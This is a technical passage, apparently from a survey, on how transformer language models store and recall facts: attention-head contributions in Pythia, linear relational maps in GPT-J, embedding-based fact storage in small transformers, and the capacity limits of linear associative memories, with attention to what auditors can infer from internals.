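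Here $x$ is the residual stream at the end of the name and $u_s$ is the unembedding vector of the sport $s$. When this formula replaced everything in the model from layer 16 onwards, the model still chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Applied as early as layer 6, the formula was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model received just the athlete's name, so Pythia-2.8b retrieves the sport whether or not the prompt mentions sports.

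This kind of probe is attractive for audits because it uses only the model's own weights and no labelled examples, so it can't have memorised the answers. An auditor could also apply it without asking about the topic, which would avoid prompting a refusal. But the study covers only athletes whose sport the model states correctly, and choosing among three sports is much easier than choosing among thousands of names. Nanda and colleagues also note that their selection may include athletes whose sport the model guessed correctly.

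They had much less success in explaining what happens inside MLP layers 2 to 6. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise full names in a single step. A neuron could do this by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. Each neuron would respond to several athletes and put out every known fact about them, and the errors would cancel across many neurons.

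Three predictions of the hypothesis failed. First, if every neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers wouldn't need each other's outputs, but cutting the connections between them clearly damaged recall. Second, the same neurons should have mattered for every fact about a person, but the neurons that mattered for nine facts about Michael Jordan barely overlapped. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance. Third, the neurons that feed the layer-16 head should have combined the two names, but in the median case they did only about 23% of the combining.

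The Google DeepMind team next tested whether the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code that later layers look up. Scrambling would stop the model from inferring that "Michael Duncan" plays basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. The early layers did make the representations of names that share a word less similar. But if they only scrambled names, a trained probe could not have identified the sport until the lookup began, and the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones from the start.

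The team found one neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players and separated them fairly well from other athletes. Removing it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But outside this set of names, the neuron also responded to text such as the word "External" in "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that these layers are best treated as a lookup table with no meaningful steps inside. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone infer that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule for the model to learn, and training needn't produce intermediate results that a person could recognise. They found small networks trained on random pairs of numbers just as hard to interpret. The argument is plausible, but they tested only a few hypotheses, and the failure of those doesn't rule out other structure.

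Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a formula for constructing MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, so we know exactly how those layers store them. Until someone establishes whether training produces the same arrangement, an auditor has a better chance of finding a fact in the model's state at the end of a name than in the weights that produced that state.

### Adding up four contributions

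The heads that carry the answer to the last position differ in what they contribute. Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts for ten relations in Pythia-2.8b, and split each head's effect on the score of a token $t$ by the position that it came from:

$$A_{ij}\; u_t \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Chughtai and colleagues defined subject heads as those that get at least ten times as much of their support for the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. The MLP layers, which promote words of the right type, are a fourth mechanism. After leaving out several components that suppress the answer, they attributed 18% of the answer's final score to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers.

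Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't answer the prompt. For example, one subject head still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many countries after "is in the country of", almost regardless of which landmark is in the prompt. Either kind of head alone will often give a wrong answer, but both kinds promote the right answer.

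To see how this works, suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of" and the candidates are three countries and one city. The scores are invented:

| Mechanism | Italy | France | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

On their own, the subject heads score Rome highest, the relation heads score France highest, and the MLP layers score France and Spain equally high. Only the mixed heads score the correct answer, Italy, highest, and only by one point. Italy has the highest total when all the scores are added, and a softmax over these four words gives it a probability of 66%.

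Pythia-2.8b's ranking for this prompt shows traces of both sources, with Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. The individual heads are also less reliable than the whole. Chughtai and colleagues applied the matrices of single heads to the states of various subjects, much as in the athlete study. A sports head returned "fight" for the Colosseum, which is understandable. But for Niels Bohr, who was Danish, a country head ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish". An auditor who relied on that head would have concluded that the model had Bohr's nationality wrong.

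The roles of attention heads change with model size. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the right answer because earlier heads had copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked that copying, the relation head they examined promoted the same list of sports for every athlete. In larger models, facts about the subject may therefore be present at other positions as well as at the subject's name.

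### The account in 2026

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe recall in much the same three steps as Geva and colleagues, with several mechanisms contributing to the last step. They investigated whether a linear probe can identify which relation the model is using.

Researchers gave four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters a sentence with blanks for two names and had the models write it out in full. Just before the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. With five example sentences for each of five relations, a probe on these separate contributions identified the relation in up to 91% of cases, compared with at most 87% for a probe on the combined attention state. A probe using only what the heads took from the last token of the first name was about 65% accurate, while guessing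 would give 20%. This fits the view that the relation reaches the last position mainly from other words in the prompt.

However, the probe's success is little evidence that the model can recall the second name, because the probe identifies the kind of fact, such as "child of", which the sentence usually expresses in words. Popovič and Färber checked whether the probe merely picked up on typical words and found that this could explain only 5 to 8% of its errors. When the probe had to choose among sixteen relations, its results varied widely by relation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and 40% for "part of".

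The components involved may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but found that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. An auditor can't assume that the layers that held a fact in GPT-J are the right ones to inspect in another model.

### Removing one contribution

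Suppose a developer removes the subject heads' contribution in the Colosseum example. Italy's score drops to 7 points while France's stays at 8, so the model now answers "France", and the probability of Italy falls from 66% to 21%. But the mixed heads still favour Italy, and the state at the end of "Colosseum" hasn't changed.

Chughtai and colleagues did something similar in Pythia-2.8b. They cut only the direct path from each mechanism to the output, because other components tend to compensate when one is deleted. For the seven landmarks whose country they asked about, cutting the relation heads' direct path raised the average loss from 0.51 to about 4.13. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the typical probability fell from 60% to under 2%. The model could no longer give the answer, even though relation heads supply hardly any information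 about the particular landmark and the heads that link the Colosseum to Italy were intact.

Conversely, the subject heads carry the right sport for athletes, but cutting them raised the loss only from 0.68 to 0.79, which lowers the typical probability of the correct answer from 51% to 45%. So how much cutting a component changes the output is a poor guide to whether that component held the fact. The mechanisms also aren't fully independent. Nanda and colleagues found that several of the most important heads for sports get much of their information from the layer-16 head, so deleting that head would weaken the others too.

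Editing raises the same problem. In a reply to a reader of *Fact Finding*, Nanda describes ROME as inserting "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. Nanda adds that someone who optimises only the model's behaviour can't distinguish a change to the original fact from a new contribution that cancels it. An auditor whose model no longer places the Colosseum in Italy should therefore also examine the state at the end of the name. The auditor should read that state with several heads, since a single head can be wrong, as the country head was about Bohr.

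## Affine maps for 47 relations in GPT-J

A language model gets from a subject's name to the answer through many attention heads and MLP layers, most of them nonlinear. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that one matrix and one constant vector closely approximate this computation for many relations. They worked mainly with GPT-J and tested 47 relations, including capitals, company headquarters, past tenses and the gender that people associate with an occupation.

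### Deriving the map

Let $s$ be the residual stream at the last token of the subject after some layer. Let $o$ be the state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, just before the unembedding. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, everything the model does in between is a function $o = F(s)$. Near the state $s_0$ of one particular subject, a smooth function is almost equal to its first-order Taylor expansion:

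$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J_0\,(s - s_0) = J_0\, s + \big(F(s_0) - J_0\, s_0\big)$$

Here $J_0$ is the Jacobian at $s_0$, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each coordinate of $o$ when a coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. The right-hand side is an affine map, meaning a matrix times $s$ plus a constant. Every smooth function has such an expansion near a given point, so the expansion alone is not evidence about language models. The hypothesis is that the same matrix and constant also approximate $o$ for other subjects, whose states may be far from $s_0$.

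To depend less on a single subject, Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad\qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i) - J_i\, s_i\big)$$

The prompt for each of the eight facts began with the other seven as completed examples, which made the relation clear. The result is an affine relation map, which most papers call a linear relational embedding (LRE).

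A state in GPT-J has 4,096 coordinates, so $W$ has more than 16 million entries. Eight pairs of states supply only about 33,000 numbers, far too few to fit $W$ by ordinary regression. A Jacobian is already a full matrix, so a few examples are enough. For most relations, the scores levelled off after five examples.

### Opposites in two dimensions

Opposites are a simple case in which a matrix can do what an offset can't. Suppose a model has two dimensions. The first coordinate encodes which end of a scale a word belongs to, and the second encodes which scale it is:

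| Word | Vector | Opposite | Vector | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | $(4, 1)$ | small | $(2, 1)$ | $(-2, 0)$ |
| small | $(2, 1)$ | big | $(4, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| hot | $(4, 2)$ | cold | $(2, 2)$ | $(-2, 0)$ |

No single offset fits all three pairs. Their average, $(-\tfrac{2}{3}, 0)$, moves the words so little that each stays nearest to itself. But this map fits all three exactly:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

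For "big", $Ws + b$ is $(-4, 1) + (6, 0) = (2, 1)$, which is the vector for "small". The matrix $W$ flips the sign of the first coordinate, and adding $b$ shifts the result back to where the word vectors are.

An affine map in two dimensions has six free parameters and three pairs supply six equations, so the fit to these three pairs doesn't show that the map works for others. We can test it on a fourth pair, "cold" and "hot". Applied to "cold", the map gives $(-2, 2) + (6, 0) = (4, 2)$, which is "hot". Hernandez and colleagues likewise tested their maps on subjects they hadn't used to compute the maps. For opposites of adjectives in GPT-J, the map's answer matched the model's 69% of the time.

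### Why the matrix term needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian was too small. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. GPT-J normalizes $s$ before other components use it and $o$ before the unembedding, so the size of a change in the input doesn't carry through to the output.

To see how this makes the Jacobian too small, take a simplified normalization that only divides a vector by its length, and two states $s_1 = (1, 0)$ and $s_2 = (0, 1)$. Stretching $s_1$ along its own direction changes nothing after normalization, so the derivative in that direction is zero. The same is true of $s_2$. The two Jacobians and their average are

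$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Going from $s_1$ to $s_2$ changes the output by $(-1, 1)$, but $W$ predicts $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The predicted change has the right direction but half the correct size, so multiplying $W$ by 2 corrects it.

Hernandez and colleagues measured the same kind of error in GPT-J by comparing the predicted change between two subjects with the actual one. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for capitals. They therefore multiplied the matrix term by a constant $\beta$:

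$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The scaling matters because the map adds a constant $b$, which is the same for every subject, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the subject gets relative to it. If there were no $b$, multiplying the output by $\beta$ would leave the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without scaling, the map returns much the same object for every subject, though they define the constant slightly differently.

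In GPT-J, the maps matched the model's answer for 43% of subjects at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at $\beta = 2.25$, averaged over relations. At $\beta = 0$, where a map gives the same answer for every subject, they still matched it for 17%. If nearly everyone in a list plays the same sport, a map that ignores the athlete will often be right. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) notes that scores also rise when the model and the map both repeat the same default answer. An auditor should therefore compare every map with its constant term alone.

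### Two tests of a map

The first test, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token:

$$\arg\max_t\; u_t \cdot (\beta W s + b) \;=\; \arg\max_t\; u_t \cdot F(s)$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and the formula leaves out the final normalization. Only the first token of the answer counts.

A faithful map might still rely on information that the model itself doesn't use. The second test, causality, therefore uses the map to change the model's answer. Suppose GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the goal is to make it answer "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues took the final state $o'$ that the model produces for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and worked backwards to the change in $s$ that should lead there:

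$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They added $\Delta s$ to the state at the end of "Miles Davis", let the rest of the model run as usual, and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction. Algebraically, $\Delta s$ should also be divided by $\beta$, but they left this out because larger edits worked better.

In the example with opposites, changing the answer for "hot" from "cold" to "small" requires $o' - o = (0, -1)$. Multiplying by the inverse of $W$ gives $\Delta s = (0, -1)$, which moves "hot" to $(4, 1)$, the vector for "big". If the map is right, the edit should similarly turn one subject into another.

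The real $W$ is harder to invert because it shrinks many directions almost to nothing, and its exact inverse would greatly amplify the noise in those directions. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted $W$ using only the directions it shrinks least, from 17 to 243 of the 4,096, depending on the relation.

### Results in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues scored only facts that GPT-J gets right, about half of the 11,000 or so in their dataset. The results for some of the relations were:

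| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Pokémon to its next evolution | 44 | 15% | 25% |
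| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

They report that the maps work for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. Their scores for individual relations suggest that "a majority" here means at least about 60% faithfulness, which 22 of the 46 listed relations reach. At a threshold of 50%, 31 would qualify. MIT News' *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* gives the success rate as more than 60%, but fewer than half of the relations reach that rate.

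GPT-J can state every fact in the test, so the map's failures count as misses. On average, the map missed about 41% of a relation's facts and recovered the other 59%. The experiment left out the facts that GPT-J gets wrong, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) scored such maps against the true answers instead and got an average score of 41%. Part of the gap between 59% and 41% presumably comes from facts that GPT-J doesn't know.

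Faithfulness and causality correlate at 0.84 across relations, which supports the view that a faithful map captures something the model uses. But this figure depends on choices that favour agreement. Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximise causality, and picked $\beta$ to maximise the agreement between the two scores. At $\beta = 1$, the correlation is 0.58. When they chose the settings to maximise faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

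Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. One likely reason is that the edited state still passes through the rest of the real model, which can correct small errors, while the faithfulness test decodes the map's output directly. The edits can also affect the text that follows. After an edit to make Google the creator of Siri, GPT-J wrote that Siri had "become a huge success within Google Maps". In most cases the edit worked about as well as replacing the whole state with the other subject's, which is the best one could expect.

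The maps hardly depend on the wording of the prompt. For capitals, four phrasings gave between 84% and 87%. A map computed from prompts with examples also worked about as well on the hidden state of a name given without other text. So an auditor can apply the map without asking the model about the topic, as with the probe for athletes' sports.

A map may extract something broader than its name suggests. Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and found groups of maps that were almost interchangeable. For example, the map for the gender associated with an occupation also worked for university degrees and character traits. They concluded that the maps extract general properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations. An auditor who gets "France" from a birthplace map has therefore learned that the model links the person to France, but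 may not have learned that the model links them to France as their birthplace.

### Why a single offset is not enough here

Hernandez and colleagues also tried a pure offset, $s + v$, where $v$ is the average of $o - s$ over the examples. It did much worse than the affine map. This is compatible with the capital-city vector result in GPT-2 Medium because the two experiments start from different states. Merullo and colleagues added their vector at the end of the prompt, in late layers, where the logit lens already decoded the stream to "Poland". Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's name in an early or middle layer, so their offset had to replace most of the network, including the attention heads that move the fact to another position.

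Like the capital-city vector, an offset changes a token's score by the same amount whatever the country, so only the logit-lens score $u_t \cdot s$ can tell Poland's capital from China's. Late in GPT-2 Medium, that score already put the right capital near the top. At the subject's name, it ranked answers far lower on average in the experiments of Geva and colleagues. With an affine map, the score of token $t$ is

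$$u_t \cdot (\beta W s + b) = \beta\,(W^\top u_t) \cdot s + u_t \cdot b$$

With the matrix, we look for Warsaw in the early state along $W^\top u_t$ instead of $u_t$, its direction in the unembedding. These two directions can be quite different. A matrix can also discard information about spelling and grammar, as the filter of Feucht and colleagues did in Llama-2-7b, while an offset leaves it in.

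The constant still matters. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model, recalls both correctly. The capitals map gave the right capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 when they kept its constant but replaced its matrix term with the one from the largest-cities map. The constant alone gave none. In the reverse swap, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the constant mostly determines the relation and the matrix term determines the country. The constant would then act much like the capital-city vector.

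### Word forms

For some relations, the matrix is almost enough by itself. Xia and Kalita (2025) computed maps for most of the 40 relations in the test set by Gladkova and colleagues and compared the full affine map with the matrix alone. Their paper, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, reports these averages for GPT-J:

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
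|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals | 90% | 95% |
| Meanings and facts | 40% | 61% |

Adding an offset to the state failed on word forms but did well on many relations about meanings and facts. This makes sense if the offset works by promoting a type of answer. Things come in only a few different colours, so promoting colour words helps a lot, but almost every noun has its own plural, so there is no short list of answers to promote.

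The matrix did more than copy the beginning of the word. It produced "children" from "child" and "women" from "woman", and its top three words for "borrow" included "borrower", "lender" and "debtor". But scoring only the first token makes some of these tasks easier. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top prediction was the full noun in only 7 of 48 cases and a stem in 35. Christ and colleagues similarly found that a map for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

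In Llama-7b, Xia and Kalita tested plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. The matrix alone reached 56% and the full map 68%, a wider gap than in English. For the colours of things, the matrix alone reached 19% and the full map 70%. They didn't test causality, and they scaled the matrix term of the full map by 7, compared with 2.25 in the original experiment.

### Company CEOs

GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies, or about 90 in Hernandez and colleagues' more detailed counts. None of the linear methods they tried gave the right CEO for more than 6% of these companies (four or five) at any layer. Rohweder and colleagues found the same weakness in OLMo-3-7B. If such a map failed to give an auditor the CEO's name, that would be almost no evidence that the model doesn't know it.

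Hernandez and colleagues note that the lowest-scoring relations have names of people or companies as answers. They suggest that the model may be unable to encode so many possible answers linearly at a single layer and may use a more complicated procedure across several layers. The scores only partly fit this explanation. Fathers, mothers and CEOs have the largest sets of answers and very low scores, but past tenses reach 95% with 76 different answers, while Pokémon evolutions reach 15% with 44. Later studies looked for other explanations, such as how often the subject and object appear together in the training data.

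A linear map for CEOs may also exist that these methods didn't find. The averaged Jacobian is only one way to estimate a map, and a regression on eight examples is a weak alternative. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian estimate crude. They trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answers and found linear structure that the Jacobian maps had missed. However, their questions had only a few possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future", so their result doesn't settle whether a linear map for CEOs exists. The causality score of 31% also suggests that the Jacobian map captures something about CEOs, even though it hardly ever produces the right name.

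The 69 may also include some lucky guesses, because answers are scored by their first token and the 287 CEOs in the dataset have only 208 different first tokens. When the correct CEO is named John, "John" counts as correct even if GPT-J would have gone on to name a different John.

### The drop in late layers

The maps also depend strongly on the layer that $s$ comes from. For athletes' sports, faithfulness was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model uses the state at a name both to store facts about the subject and to predict the next word, and that in late layers it may erase the facts to make room for the prediction.

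They tested this by removing the words between subject and object, so that the prompt was a list of athletes, each followed directly by a sport. Faithfulness then kept improving through the late layers. Their hypothesis predicts this, but it would have happened even if the hypothesis were false. Without words in between, the end of the name is also the end of the prompt, so $s$ and $o$ are states at the same position, and the map has less to approximate as the layer of $s$ gets closer to the last one.

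The original drop may have a similarly simple cause. When other words separate the name from the position where the model gives its answer, the state at the name can influence the answer only through attention heads in later layers. Once those heads have copied the sport, changing the state at the name no longer changes the answer. The Jacobian then shrinks towards zero, leaving only the map's constant term, even if the sport is still present at the name. Hernandez and colleagues make a related point about causality, which falls even earlier. If they edit the state at the name in a late layer, earlier layers have already passed on information about the original subject.

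A trained probe doesn't depend on whether later layers use the state, so it can help separate the two explanations. Valer and colleagues trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and found that more abstract properties were easiest to extract from the middle layers. This gives the erasure hypothesis some support, though they used whole sentences instead of names. An auditor whose map fails in a late layer should first try earlier ones. For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues chose only layers in the first half of the network, using layer 3 for capitals and none later than layer 11.

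## Small transformers trained on invented facts

Real facts are often easy to guess. A person with a Polish name is probably Polish, so a linear readout may give the right nationality even if the model never learned it. To rule this out, researchers train small transformers from scratch on randomly invented facts. The researchers then know every fact in the training data, and a readout can do better than chance on subjects it wasn't fitted on only if the model learned those facts.

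### Subjects as stacks of answers

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a single-layer transformer using invented facts about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. For each relation, a random one-to-one function assigns an answer to every subject, and all relations draw on the same $N$ answers. For example, Ben could be Ada's teacher and also someone's neighbour. The model has to predict the answer from the subject and the relation.

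Their main theorem states that a one-layer transformer can get all $NR$ facts right with vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width is also proportional to $R \log N$. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only $6R$ coordinates.

The proof constructs such a model. Every answer gets a code of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$, and a subject's embedding is a stack of the codes for its answers, with one block per relation. Here is a version with two relations and codes of only three numbers, where Ben is $(1, 1, -1)$ and Cem is $(-1, 1, 1)$:

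| Token | Teacher block | Neighbour block | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $(1, 1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1, 1)$ | 0 |
| "teacher" | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 1 |
| "neighbour" | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 2 |

Attention adds the vectors of subject and relation. For "Ada, neighbour", the sum contains both of Ada's answers and the number 2. The MLP then computes a penalty for each block $\ell$ from the relation number $j$, $f_\ell = 2\,|j - \ell|$, and applies this function to every coordinate $c$ in the block:

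$$[c - f_\ell]_+ - [-c - f_\ell]_+$$

The brackets stand for ReLU. If the penalty is 0, the function returns $c$ unchanged. If it is 2 or more, both brackets contain negative numbers and the result is 0. In the example, the teacher block has a penalty of 2 and becomes 0, and the neighbour block has a penalty of 0 and stays $(-1, 1, 1)$, which represents Cem.

The facts are all in the embedding table. This MLP contains no information about Ada and would work just as well for a town with different teachers and neighbours. The table has $N$ rows of length $d$, so its size still grows slightly faster than the number of facts, and the total number of parameters is about the same as if the MLP stored the facts.

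### Linear for one relation, nonlinear across relations

If the question is always about neighbours, a matrix that copies the second block and drops everything else is enough to get from Ada to Cem. An affine relation map does the same kind of job for one relation. But a single linear map can't serve both relations. To see why, add a fourth person, Dan, whose teacher is Cem and whose neighbour is Ben, the reverse of Ada's. A linear map applied to the sum of subject and relation gives

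$$\text{score(Ben)} - \text{score(Cem)} = a_{\text{subject}} + c_{\text{relation}}$$

For Ada, this must be positive for "teacher" and negative for "neighbour", so $c_{\text{teacher}}$ must be larger than $c_{\text{neighbour}}$, but for Dan $c_{\text{teacher}}$ must be smaller. Both can't be true, so the model needs a nonlinear step to combine subject and relation. Attention can provide this step instead of an MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a construction with one attention head per relation, in which the softmax makes each head read the subject only if the prompt contains that head's relation.

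The contradiction arises only because Ben and Cem are possible answers to both questions. Addition can be enough for relations whose answers don't overlap, such as capitals and currencies. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, assume that no two relations share an answer. In one of their constructions, only the correct answer gets support from both the subject and the relation, much as when Pythia-2.8b recalls that the Colosseum is in Italy.

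### What training finds

A construction shows that a solution exists, but training might find a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with attention fixed to average the two vectors. With $d = 128$, the models memorised every fact for every number of relations tested. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 for 16 relations, so the construction is far from the most compact solution.

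For comparison, they froze the subjects' embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model. Memorising 16 relations then took $d = 512$. The MLP's width was $4d$, so it had about 2.1 million weights instead of 131,000. They also varied the number of subjects, $N$, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and searched for the smallest $d$ that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this $d$ grew with the logarithm of $N$, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to $N$ if the MLP's width was fixed, and to $\sqrt{N}$ if the MLP widened along with $d$.

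They then fitted one linear map per relation from the subjects' embeddings to the answers' and tested it on other subjects. With learned embeddings, the maps were almost always right, provided the model was large enough to memorise the facts. With frozen embeddings, they scored at chance because random vectors that never change can't contain facts. Maps fitted to the state after attention also did poorly. Yet the larger of these models answered every question correctly, so a linear readout at the subject can fail to recover facts that the model recalls perfectly.

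Ravfogel and colleagues ran the maps in reverse to test whether the models with learned embeddings use the information the maps extract. They computed the smallest change to a state that should replace one answer, such as Ada's neighbour, and checked whether the model gave the new answer and kept its answers for other relations. The geometric mean of the two success rates was high for all models with enough capacity. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers report each model's best result over different numbers of directions in the map.

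In a stronger test, Ravfogel and colleagues invented an entirely new set of facts. They left the trained MLP unchanged and used the old maps to calculate what each subject's embedding should be if the new facts were true. Without further training, the model got a substantial share of the new facts right. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have failed, as the models with frozen embeddings did on the same test.

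The mistakes of models that are too small also fit this account. With 16 relations and $d = 48$, a model with learned embeddings was right 59% of the time. In 84% of its errors, it gave the answer to a different relation for the same subject, such as Ada's teacher instead of her neighbour. A model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy did so in 39% of its errors, and random wrong answers would do so 0.4% of the time. In the first model's errors, the correct answer typically ranked third among 4,096, so an auditor can't infer from such an error that the model lacks the fact.

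Chained questions, such as "Who is the teacher of Ada's neighbour?", are much harder for this mechanism. To answer a chain of $k$ relations at once, a model needs either embeddings with about $R^k \log N$ coordinates or an MLP about as wide as the number of facts. If it can write out the intermediate answers, $R \log N + k$ coordinates are enough, up to a constant factor. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and $d = 256$, models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect on chains of four with 16 relations, while models that answered directly did much worse as chains got longer. A wrong answer to a chained question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one of the facts.

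### How many facts fit in a matrix

When the embeddings can't change, the model has to store the facts in its weights. The simplest way to do this is a linear associative memory, which adds up one matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_i u_i\, e_i^\top \qquad\qquad We_k = u_k\,(e_k \cdot e_k) + \sum_{i \neq k} u_i\,(e_i \cdot e_k)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of a subject and $u_i$ the vector of its answer. Multiplying $W$ by $e_k$ gives the vector of the right answer plus interference from all the other facts. The interference disappears if the subjects' vectors are at right angles to each other, but $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ such vectors. Nichani and colleagues proved that with random vectors, which are nearly at right angles, the matrix can store $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors. The number of facts an MLP can store also grows almost linearly with its number of weights. They saw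 the same growth when they trained one-layer transformers of many shapes, where more attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the exact limit. The largest number of facts $p$ that any $d \times d$ matrix can store satisfies

$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

as $d$ grows towards infinity. They derived this for a simplified problem in which every subject has its own set of competing answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, then proved it for the original problem, in which all subjects share the same answers.

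A rough argument explains the formula. If the vectors have length about 1, the correct answer scores about 1, while the wrong answers scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p}/d$. The highest of $p$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ standard deviations above zero. Recall starts to fail when it catches up with the correct answer:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}}{d}\,\sqrt{2 \log p} = 1$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the limit.

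The logarithm here is natural, because Giorlandino and colleagues write the probability $(1/p)^p$ as $e^{-p \log p}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of GPT-J, the formula requires $p \ln p = 8{,}388{,}608$, so $p$ is about 628,000. Base 2, which the theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues uses, would wrongly give about 447,000. The simple sum of matrices above reaches only a quarter of the limit for $p \log p$, or about 174,000 facts. An optimal matrix stores more by raising every correct score just above its strongest competitor instead of letting the correct scores vary widely. Real matrices can also store more facts than the formula predicts, because the formula becomes exact only very slowly as $d$ grows. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise the figure for $d = 4{,}096$ to about 861,000.

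These figures apply to a single matrix that stores one-to-one facts for one relation between fixed random vectors. They don't measure the capacity of GPT-J, which has many matrices, nonlinear layers and learned embeddings. Picking one of 628,000 answers takes about 19 bits, and the matrix has about 27 weights per fact, so it stores roughly 0.7 bits per weight. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured 2 bits per parameter in language models trained on invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

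An auditor can also use the limit to work out how much a probe can memorise. A linear map between vectors with 4,096 coordinates can store hundreds of thousands of arbitrary pairs, far more than a typical probe's training set contains.

### Where the facts end up

Ravfogel and colleagues changed a model's facts by replacing its embeddings and keeping its MLP. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts, and the model gave the new answers. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored almost perfectly on a measure that also penalises unwanted changes, while existing editing methods scored as low as about 30%.

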